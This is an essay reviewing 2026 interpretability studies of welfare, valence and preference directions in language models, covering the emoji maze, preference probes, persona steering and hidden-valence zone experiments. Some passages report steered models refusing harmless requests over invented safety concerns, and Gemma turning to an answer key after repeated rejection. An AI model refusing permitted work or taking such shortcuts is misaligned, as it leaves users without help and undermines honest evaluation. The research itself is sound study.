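A different axis from the same games, the "boundary" axis, did influence choices. It compares all of the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion with all of the next one, written after the first +1. After DPO, the preferred word scored higher on this axis in both places. Adding the axis to an option in the user's list raised the rate at which the model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%.

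The researchers conclude that the boundary axis encodes roughly how good something is, or how likely it is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis encodes the assistant's confidence in its own course. An assistant can be confident in its course even when another option would have been better. The evidence for the boundary axis is thinner than for the value axis. Steering along the boundary axis moved choices by only 6.4 percentage points on ten words, and the contrast used to extract it also includes the difference between an earlier and a later turn. Directions fitted to a model's choices, such as the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues, are a more direct way to look for desirability.

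Scores on ordinary chat prompts fit the "right track" reading. Among some 57,000 prompts sent to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, narrow requests scored highest, such as extracting a figure from a passage in a fixed format. Questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored lowest, as did a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The extraction task has clearer criteria for success than the synopsis, which seems a more plausible explanation for their scores than the model liking data extraction and disliking ballet. Jiang and colleagues did not find these patterns when they scored the same prompts in the base model, before post-training.

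Further training also changed the scores. Training on example answers to school mathematics or multiple-choice science raised the scores of held-out answers from the same benchmark, but not of answers to a harder mathematics benchmark. The researchers also rebuilt the axis in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had learned to recognise a fictional company as an evaluator. Prompts mentioning the company scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than deployment prompts. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or evaluations may simply have clearer criteria.

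### The emoji maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a similar direction by giving a model actual rewards. They call it the functional welfare axis, where functional welfare is a model's internal estimate of its success or failure in pursuing its goals. They use "functional" to indicate that they make no claim about experience.

The researchers wanted a task with no good or bad associations, so they built a maze of emoji. A task like writing insecure code has such associations, because models have already been trained on plenty of text linking insecure code with bad behaviour. In the maze, the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives a line of text with its coordinates and the emoji on each side, and answers N, E, S or W. A triangular ruler adds 20 to the reward, a card index subtracts 10, and a receipt subtracts 0.1 per step. The researchers call these tiles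 Gold, Mold and Path, but never show the model those names.

After RL training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations on runs ending at each kind of tile and subtracted the average for the other runs. This gave a reward vector and a punishment vector that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Swapping the emoji that earned reward and punishment reproduced the effects, so the effects don't come from a hidden association with rulers or card indexes. The same pattern appeared across model sizes, model families and RL algorithms. It also largely persisted when they replaced RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

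Adding the punishment vector in unrelated settings made the model express more negative sentiment and less confidence, backtrack more and refuse harmless requests. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects. On mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, the model's activations lay further along the direction from punishment to reward when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly.

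The researchers also compared the welfare axis with an emotion axis. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that Anthropic researchers had earlier derived vectors for 171 emotions from short stories, and found that these varied mainly along an axis running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. The reward vector fell on the pleasant side and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, but the cosine between the two axes was only 0.12. That is about six times what a random direction would typically give in this model's 2,560 dimensions, but the emotion axis still accounts for under 2% of the squared length of the welfare axis.

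### Evidence that the axis existed before the maze

Han and colleagues added the trained model's vectors to the original model, which had never seen the maze, and got the same four effects. The original model's later layers must therefore already have responded to something in the vectors. If maze training had created the axis, those layers would never have learned to respond to it, and the vectors should have acted much like random ones. The effects also appeared in models trained only on next-word prediction, so they don't require assistant training either.

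The researchers conclude that training moves the activations for good and bad maze runs onto an axis the model already uses for success and failure. Vectors from the original model's maze runs support this because, unlike vectors taken after training, they did not line up with pleasant and unpleasant emotions. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up study in which, before RL, the axis already had a small but reliable share of the directions a model can put into words, and training amplified it.

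I find the inference convincing for some part of the vector.

The test can't show that the whole direction existed before the maze training. If a tenth of it were a general signal that something has gone wrong and the rest were specific to mazes, the original model might respond only to that tenth, and the test would give the same result.

### One general axis or several things at once

Han and colleagues titled the conference version of their paper *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, and "shared" is the part of the claim that most needs testing. A vector that changes sentiment, confidence, refusal and backtracking together may represent one variable that affects all four, or it may combine several variables, because a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups. For example, one could remove the component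 for stated confidence and check whether the other three effects remain.

The near-opposition of the two vectors looks like evidence for a single axis, but the method produces some of it. Call the average activations for Gold, Mold and Path runs g, m and p. The vectors are then

v_Gold = g − (m + p)/2

v_Mold = m − (g + p)/2

Suppose the three averages are equally far apart, as with g = (1,0,0), m = (0,1,0) and p = (0,0,1). The cosine between the Gold and Mold vectors is then −0.5, even though nothing makes Gold the opposite of Mold. Without Path runs, the cosine would be exactly −1 regardless of what the model had learned.

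This baseline matters for David Africa's replication in *functional-wellbeing*, a public collection of models and vectors. Africa gives the original cosine as about −0.85 and found −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, well past the baseline, but −0.54 in Qwen3-4B, barely past it. The cosine was +0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze and +0.15 in Qwen3-14B early in training. A positive value means that Gold and Mold runs resemble each other more than they resemble Path runs, so early in training Qwen3-14B had presumably learned that two of the tiles were special but not that they were opposites. Africa also warns that the cosine is strongly negative in the early layers of every model because the tiles are different emoji, so only the late layers are informative.

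Andy Han, the first author, addressed the contrast in reply to a reader's questions, saying that the Path runs were included mainly to make the test of opposition meaningful and that the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line. Han also reports that the opposition held when the team subtracted only the Path average from each of the other two. This is a much harder test, because the two resulting directions would have a cosine of +0.5 if the three averages were equally distant from one another.

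The contrast also includes the difference between following a learned policy and departing from it. A trained model rarely steps on Mold, so a run that ends there is a mistake relative to that policy. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning, which provides no rewards but teaches the model which moves are right, gives much the same axis as RL. The axis may therefore reflect error more than reward.

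The most obvious alternative explanation is confidence, since a model that is less sure of itself might well backtrack, refuse and sound gloomier. Han reports that correct answers still lay further towards reward than incorrect answers given with similar confidence, so the axis reflects more than the confidence measured. It could still reflect a better internal estimate of whether the answer is right, which would produce the same result. Jiang and colleagues define value as the likelihood of success, so confidence is close to the proposed meaning of their value axis. Their inverted question does rule out confidence in whatever the model is saying.

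Separating confidence from welfare would require cases where the two conflict. For example, a model that has proved its task impossible should be very confident in its conclusion while doing badly at its goal. If the model's projection onto the axis falls in such cases, the axis tracks welfare, and if it rises, the axis tracks confidence.

Han conceded in the same exchange that the tests outside the maze are also fairly narrow. Mathematics and general-knowledge questions have right answers, and a model trained on exams has had much practice judging them. These questions provide little evidence about goals like comforting a user or negotiating a price, where success is partial and hard to recognise. Han did not know whether the vectors track the total reward of a run or only its final tile, but expected them to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones.

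The reader also asked whether the trained model sees itself as wanting Gold. Han had expected it to, but the results were unclear, and Han tentatively interpreted them to mean that the model does not like the Gold emoji outside the maze. The team did not study this rigorously. If Han's interpretation is right, it matches the footnote on the value axis, where reaching the ruler indicates to the model that the maze is going well but does not make rulers attractive elsewhere.

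Williams raises a related objection to interpreting such directions as pleasure and displeasure. The directions respond systematically to events and come in degrees, but so would a preference, a judgement that something is valuable, or a belief that a goal has been met. Pleasure also motivates a creature to continue or repeat what it is doing, and displeasure motivates it to stop. Williams finds less evidence of this in models. Backtracking is arguably a case of stopping, but it would be stronger evidence if a model chose between tasks according to where each one put it on the axis. The experiments with hidden valence, described next, test something close to this.

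The two axes may be the same direction. Jiang and colleagues consider the maze results consistent with their own, and both axes affect confidence and backtracking. But the main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose activation spaces differ, so comparing the axes directly requires building both in the same model. If they share only a small component, that component alone could produce the similar effects, as with the prompt types that Braun and colleagues compared.

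It is also unclear how much the axis affects behaviour without steering. Jhaveri and colleagues note that welfare-like states in ordinary use are weaker and less consistent than steered ones. In a preliminary experiment, they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers without steering the model. Several signs of frustration increased, and the rate at which the model looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. To find out whether failure changes behaviour through the welfare axis, researchers could ablate the axis during the rejections and check whether the model still turns to the answer key.

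## Experiments on what models choose

The value axis and the maze vectors mostly changed how confidently a model went about a task. There is much less evidence that they change which option a model picks, which is the more usual sign of what someone values. Two studies from 2026 looked at choices directly. One fitted a direction to thousands of choices between tasks. The other attached a good or bad internal state to a meaningless label and checked whether the model would go back to that label.

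### From choices to utilities

Fitting a direction to preferences requires a number for how strongly the model prefers each option. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) got these numbers by asking 23 models to choose "A" or "B" from pairs of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of answering "A", and recorded how often the model picked each event.

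They then assumed that an option's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². This gives

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1. The fitted utilities are the values of μ that, together with the variances, make the observed choices most probable.

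Suppose every variance is ½, so the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. A model picks a maths problem over a poem 84% of the time, and the poem over a tax form 69% of the time. Since Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the maths problem's utility is one unit above the poem's, and the poem's is half a unit above the tax form's. The model should therefore pick the maths problem over the tax form Φ(1.5) = 93% of the time. If it does so only half the time, no set of utilities with these variances fits all three results. A good fit is evidence that the preferences are coherent. Only differences between utilities matter, so a utility of zero doesn't mean the model is indifferent.

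Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They also trained linear probes to predict, from activations, the utilities they had fitted to each model's choices. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that utilities can be read from activations, not that steering activations would change choices, and it concerns hypothetical events that the model never has to act on.

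### A probe for task preferences

Gilg and colleagues made the choices slightly more consequential: the model had to carry out whichever task it picked. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that put values in conflict. After fitting a utility to each task, they showed the model the tasks one at a time and recorded the activation around the end of the user's message, before any reply. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimises

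Σ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activation for task i. The last term penalises large weights, since Gemma's 5,376 dimensions would otherwise let the probe fit the 4,000 training tasks perfectly. Another 1,000 tasks served to choose λ and the last 1,000 to test the probe. The weight vector w is the preference vector.

On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe could do fairly well just by learning that the model prefers mathematics, so Gilg and colleagues also trained probes with each of 14 topics left out in turn and tested them on the missing topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. Probes trained on the output of a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about, did worse in both tests.

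An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives a sense of how much of the signal is description. On unseen topics, a probe on a small text encoder scored 0.35, while probes on Gemma scored 0.63 before post-training and 0.82 after it, so much of what the probe uses was already there before post-training.

When an instruction such as "you adore cheese" changed how often the model chose cheese-related tasks, the probe's scores for those tasks also changed, and the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the instructions conflicted, for example when a model told to love cheese and find maths tedious was given a maths problem about cheese.

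A probe that only detected which topic the prompt mentioned might pass some of these tests. The best evidence that the probe does more than this comes from ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which expressed either fascination or boredom with the same subject. Both versions mention the subject, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in score. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest difference in score between the versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

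### Changing the persona

A harder test uses a character whose standards oppose the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a compliant reply to each, and read the probe at the end of the reply. On average, the harmful request scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross.

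The text-encoder probe's difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the words of the persona prompt narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. The same was true in Gemma of another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has an inner life. The reversal under Kross is what one would expect of an evaluative direction.

However, the flip appeared cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but stayed negative.

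Gilg and colleagues also measured utilities separately for six prompted personas and applied the assistant's probe to each persona's activations. The utilities of one persona, Kross, correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would therefore be expected to correlate with Kross's utilities at about −0.146, but the assistant's probe correlated with them at +0.243. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's activations, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

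These results show that the personas share some of their preference representation, but perhaps not most of it. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in Kross's utilities. Across pairs of non-assistant personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. The sign of the Kross result may depend on details of the set-up. In the earlier report, which used a character of the same name on the same model, the assistant's probe gave predictions that correlated at −0.16 with that character's utilities. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 when the probe was trained on one persona to 0.71 when it was trained on four.

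Results for personas trained into the weights are mixed. A probe from Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters that Gilg and colleagues tried. But when they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's. Prompting may reuse a representation that fine-tuning partly replaces. The models also differ in size and design, so it is hard to know which difference explains the mixed results.

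### Steering one task against another

To test whether the preference vector controls choices, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in a prompt, added the vector to the tokens of one and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. They steered at layer 23 of Gemma and tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. At a strength of 6% of the average activation norm, the probability of choosing a task was about 0.99 when they added the vector to it and about 0.01 when they subtracted it. The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other benign. They chose 6% after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact strength chosen.

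Pushing only one task had about half the effect of pushing both. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down could stop the model from ever choosing it, while pushing one up made little difference, probably because the model's preference for most harmless tasks was already high.

The same vector also worked under each of the six personas. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the smallest rise was 0.81. Kross chose the benign task when steered towards it, even though this went against the persona prompt, so the vector doesn't just make the model follow that prompt more closely.

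Steering transferred across personas much better than prediction did. A plausible reason is that predicting Kross's utilities requires the vector to capture how Kross rates each task, whereas steering sets a high or low rating directly. Steering therefore only requires the later layers to respond to ratings in the same way for every persona. The swing of 0.90 is good evidence that the personas act on ratings in the same way, but not that they rate tasks by the same standards.

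In open-ended text, the vector amplified whichever persona was active. On questions that call for self-reflection, a judge's rating of how evil Kross sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. Kross's change wasn't only due to fewer refusals, since these questions gave the model nothing to refuse. A contrarian persona seemed to become more contrarian. The default assistant instead refused harmless requests over invented safety concerns under negative steering, and sometimes dismissed work as beneath it under strong positive steering. One vector can thus strengthen different goals, which is a problem for using it to set a model's goals.

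When Gilg and colleagues ablated the preference vector, removing it from every token, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction left only 75–96% unchanged. They think the model probably computes its choice along many directions, so it can do without this one. They also consider it possible that removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, but the effect of the random directions counts against that. Gemma doesn't seem to need the preference vector to choose, even though adding the vector can determine its choice.

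### What holds only on Gemma

Steering succeeded only in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues ran a pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B, trying six layers and ten pairs of tasks. The preference vector hardly affected choices, although the probe predicted utilities better than in Gemma.

| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
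| Scores follow instructed likes and dislikes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful tasks score above benign ones for the evil persona | At the end of the reply | No |
| Largest swing in choice at 5% strength | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Even at twice the average activation norm, the swing in Qwen stayed below 0.2, with no clear trend as steering strength increased. One possible reason is that Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Other researchers have found that adding a single vector is less effective in such models. A larger model might also keep its personas' preferences more separate. Ten pairs in one model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The tests of transfer between prompted personas, the persona steering and the open-ended results come only from Gemma.

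### Two meaningless zones

The preference vector was fitted to choices, so its effect on them is perhaps not very surprising. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a vector from text unrelated to choosing. They computed the difference between the model's mean middle-layer activations on short first-person passages depicting good states, such as relief and contentment, and on passages depicting bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They also removed the ten main axes of variation among neutral passages. They call the result a valence vector, where valence means how good or bad a state is.

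In each session, the model "visits" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it writes a few sentences about its experience. Berg and Kaiser add the valence vector only during visits to one of the zones. They then switch steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

Models tended to choose a zone more often after positive steering and less often after negative steering. The obvious explanation is that they were responding to what they had written. Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B wrote of crushing silence and menacing shadows, and a model could avoid a zone because of that description alone, without relying on any hidden state. Berg and Kaiser used the model's KV cache to separate this effect from any others.

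At each attention step, a model turns a token's activation into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token receives when the model processes a later one, and the values carry the information that the later token takes in. The model stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Adding a steering vector to an activation changes the keys and values in later layers, and these stay in the cache after steering stops. Two conversations with the same words can therefore leave different caches if only one was steered.

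Berg and Kaiser measure choice by the margin

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

After a steered session, they compute m from the original cache. They then run the same text through the model again without steering and compute m from the new cache. The two effects are

text channel = m(unsteered cache)

hidden-state channel = m(original cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In OLMo, both increased with the steering dose. But the text came from a steered model, so the hidden state may have mattered only because it matched the mood of the words. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its passages without steering and added the vector only while it reread the passages about one zone, so the visible text was the same at every dose. The hidden-state effect was about as large as before.

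In one OLMo session, full positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. If the model could only name one of the two zones, this would raise the probability of the steered zone from 86% to 97%. The model picked that zone in both cases, so steering can clearly change the margin without changing the answer.

### How far the hidden effect extends

Berg and Kaiser found robust hidden-state effects in five of seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In those five, random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, as did vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. These concept vectors are a stricter control than random ones because they carry a meaning the model can use.

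In every model that had shown an effect, the effect reversed when the model was asked which zone it would rather avoid. Positive steering therefore does more than make a zone's name a more likely answer. Steering also shifted the margin in the expected direction in all seven models when each visit had no description of the zone, only its name and an empty reply, although in Gemma the shift was no larger than with random vectors.

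The steered state seems to become a property of the zone rather than a memory of the model's own state there. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the model's visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The zones resemble the tasks in the Gemma experiments, where the vector also marks an option as good or bad.

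### Preference optimisation and the removal of negative states

OLMo's developers published versions from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could check when the effect appears. It was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the increase came with DPO, and the final stage of reinforcement learning slightly reduced the effect. The valence vector hardly changed, with cosines above 0.995 between vectors built at different stages. Training thus seems to have connected an existing direction to choice. Berg and Kaiser compare this with the finding in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that maze training uses a direction already in the model.

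Some of this may only reflect DPO making the model's answers to questions about preference more decisive. That would increase both margins without any new link between valence and choice, and the text channel also grew sharply during DPO. Checking whether margins for neutral questions, such as which zone came first, grew by as much would help test this explanation.

In a last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that removed the valence vector, which they described to the model only as an "adjustment" to its processing. The model called the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% under half-strength negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. It sometimes called the tool while denying that it had any experiences. The abstract of *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 follow-up to the work of Mazeika and colleagues, likewise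 reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can.

Williams found little evidence that states like these motivate a model to stop what it is doing, and the removal rates are some of that evidence. They are weaker evidence than the results on zones because the steering was still on when the model decided whether to call the tool. A vector built partly from passages about frustration, some of them about failing technology, could make a reset more likely just by making the model write as if something were broken. The model also did little to seek out positive states. After full positive steering, it used a second tool to bring the state back in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

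### Why Gemma responds in one design and not robustly in the other

Gemma-3-27B gave the clearest results for Gilg and colleagues and some of the weakest for Berg and Kaiser. The timing of the steering is unlikely to explain the difference, because neither study steers the tokens where the model answers. Berg and Kaiser switch steering off before the choice, and Gilg and colleagues steer only the tokens of the tasks, which also come before it. In both studies, the vector can affect the answer only through what the model stored about earlier tokens.

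A more important difference is that Gilg and colleagues steer both options with equal strength in opposite directions, while Berg and Kaiser steer only one zone. Gemma tended to avoid a zone after any kind of steering, and more so at higher doses. This lowers the margin for both positive and negative vectors, which hides the effect of valence. When both options are steered, the aversion applies to both and largely cancels.

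Berg and Kaiser remove this bias in another way, by taking half the difference between the margin for "continue" and the margin for "avoid". If steering only makes the model less likely to name a zone, both margins fall and the difference stays the same. By this measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random vectors in all seven models. Gemma is therefore sensitive to hidden valence, though the effect in Gemma shrank again at the largest doses.

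The layer probably matters as well. Berg and Kaiser add the vector at layer 31 of 62, but Gilg and colleagues find that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. In the earlier report, using a direction from layer 31 to push two tasks opposite ways moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the pairs were borderline.

A further experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests why. They copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one prompt into another that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at any one layer between 28 and 34 usually flipped the model's choice. By those layers, information about the choice has apparently moved from the task tokens to the end of the message, so a vector added to the task tokens at layer 31 comes late. *Negative Before Positive*, a study of open models, locates negative valence in early layers and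 positive valence in middle to late ones, so there may be no single layer that suits steering both.

Berg and Kaiser's full dose for Gemma was 15% of the typical activation norm, compared with 6% for Gilg and colleagues, so too small a dose can't explain the weak result. The dose may have been too large. Gemma's ability to repeat the passages word for word fell at high doses, so it may have had less information about what happened in each zone when choosing between them.

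The two vectors may also represent different things, because a passage about relief expresses how someone feels, while a utility measures which task the model would rather do. Neither study reports the cosine between such vectors in the same model. The simplest next step would be to repeat the zone experiment on Gemma at layer 23, steering the two zones in opposite directions, once with each vector.

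### Preference, valence and value

These experiments make it more puzzling that the value axis did not influence choice, because Jiang and colleagues steered an option's tokens in the user's message, much as Gilg and colleagues did.

| Direction | Source | Text steered | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Choices between tasks | Two tasks, in opposite directions | 0.01 to 0.99 in Gemma-3-27B |
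| Valence vector | Passages about good and bad states | Visits to one of two zones | Margin rises with dose in five of seven models |
| Value axis | The assistant's text before and after meeting a criterion | One option in a list | No increase in Qwen3-8B |
| Boundary axis | The assistant's text before and after the first approval | One option in a list | 37.7% to 44.1% in Qwen3-8B |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course. If so, its failure to affect choices makes sense, because an option the user has only listed is not yet part of any course. The preference vector comes from activations recorded just before the assistant replies, when the model has considered a task but not begun it, which is much more like considering an option on a list. The explanation can't simply be that directions from the assistant's text fail on the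 user's text, because the boundary axis also comes from the assistant's text and did affect choices a little.

Some of the contrast comes from differences in experimental design. Jiang and colleagues steered only one option. In Gemma, steering one option had only about half the effect of steering both, and pushing a harmless option up did little even with the preference vector. The lack of an increase with the value axis is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison with downward steering is more informative. Pushing a task down with the preference vector made Gemma avoid it, and pushing it up never did. With the value axis, the option was chosen less often whichever way it was steered, so steering seems more likely to have disrupted the model's representation of the option than to have changed how highly the model rated it.

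Layer depth could also contribute. The value axis comes from layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, which is relatively deeper than layer 23 of 62 in Gemma. If Qwen3-8B also moves its choice away from the option tokens around the middle of the network, layer 21 would be slightly late. The boundary axis, at layer 19, had only a small effect, which fits this explanation.

The comparison also confounds differences between directions with differences between models. No one has shown that a preference vector steers choices in any Qwen model, and in Qwen-3.5-122B it did not. It might also fail in Qwen3-8B. Separating the two explanations requires building all the directions in one model and steering the same options with each.

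The zone experiment offers a fairer test of the value axis because the model writes its own passages about each zone. A researcher could steer those passages towards high value and see whether the model then returned to the zone more often. If it did, the model would be carrying over being on the right track to the place where it happened. If the model wrote more confidently but showed no preference for the zone, the value axis would represent only confidence.

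## Comparisons with theories of human values

Preference and valence each run along a single scale, but there are many human values, such as security, achievement and tradition, and psychologists have theories about how they relate to one another. These theories provide another way to test steering vectors. A vector labelled "security" should be similar to the vectors for compatible values and point away from those for conflicting ones.

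### Two theories and the test they allow

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, published in 1992, distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has four broad groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

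Moral foundations theory instead divides morality into distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It groups care and fairness as "individualising" and the other three as "binding". A revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory does not arrange these concerns in a circle or in pairs of opposites, so it makes coarser predictions about steering vectors.

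Schwartz's circle can be turned into numbers. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, use a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. For two values k steps apart, the predicted cosine between their vectors is

cos(18° × k)

For example, freedom of action and stimulation are one step apart, so their predicted cosine is 0.95. Obedience to rules is ten steps from freedom of action and nine from stimulation, so its predicted cosines with them are −1 and −0.95.

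Suppose a model's vectors give 0.6, −0.3 and −0.2 for the same three pairs. These numbers are far from the predictions but in the right order, so their rank correlation with the theory is 1. Swapping the −0.3 and the −0.2 would reduce it to 0.5. Swapping the 0.6 and the −0.2 would also give 0.5, even though stimulation would then be closer to obedience than to freedom. A middling correlation can therefore come from trivial or serious errors.

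Before computing the cosines, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes what they have in common. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so some cosines must be negative whatever the model has learned, much as the maze vectors were partly opposed by construction. The evidence therefore comes from which pairs have negative cosines.

### Which vectors follow the circle

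Abootorabi and colleagues assembled about 26,000 questions, each with an answer that expresses a value and a neutral one. Most of the questions come from real arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values. A language model wrote the neutral answers.

The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four start from the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. One is the ordinary difference of means. Sparse activation steering takes the difference after a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features) has processed the activations. SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the difference of means, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) use the model's training loss or output probabilities to find a change that favours the value-aligned answer. To compare all seven, the researchers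 used the average change each method makes to the activations as its vector.

The table shows two results for each of the two base models: the rank correlation with Schwartz's circle, and how many percentage points more often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value.

| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
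| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Without steering, the models' activations correlate with the circle at 0.22 and 0.24. All four methods based on activation differences give higher correlations, and the other three give lower ones. A likely reason is that a difference of activations retains the model's own representation of a value, while an optimised vector only has to change the answer.

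Even the best correlation, 0.51, explains only about a quarter of the variance. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, understates the uncertainty because the test treats the 190 cosines as independent, although they all come from 20 vectors. The same split between methods appears in both models, which is more convincing than the p-value.

The fit improved with size within each model family, which is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. For differences of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1- and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3. Size doesn't fully explain the fit, since Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38. Small gaps between models are unreliable, because the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for differences of means on Llama-3.1-8B.

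The fit was weaker in the version of Qwen3.5-9B that had undergone instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In that version, the correlation was 0.33 for sparse activation steering and 0.24 for differences of means. The researchers made this comparison in only one model.

To check whether the geometry came from the wording of the examples, they also rebuilt the vectors from new examples and from paraphrases of every question and answer. The difference-of-means correlation in Qwen was almost unchanged, at 0.44 with the new examples and 0.46 with the paraphrases.

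A harder problem is that one argument can express several values. If many arguments used to build the benevolence vector also express universalism, the two vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the correlation in Qwen fell to 0.32 for differences of means and 0.31 for sparse activation steering. The raw-activation baseline also fell, so the change of sample probably caused part of the drop. Only about half of the new examples had a single label, so overlapping labels may still explain some of the remaining correlation.

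### Whether good geometry means good control

In Qwen, a vector's fit to the circle barely predicts how well it steers. OPT has almost no detectable value geometry, yet it gains nearly as much as sparse activation steering. In Llama, the three methods with the best geometry gain at least 17 points and no other method gains more than 7.5, which contradicts Abootorabi and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of method steer about equally well. In both models, at least for these methods, optimised vectors don't steer better than differences of means, contrary to Hewitt's claim.

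The researchers then steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With the methods based on activation differences, neighbouring values tended to gain more than opposing ones. The other three methods showed little of this pattern in Qwen and the reverse in Llama. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, a vector's fit to the circle correlated at 0.84 with how closely these side effects followed the theory. Its gain on the target value correlated almost as strongly, at 0.78, so geometry adds little as a predictor on this measure.

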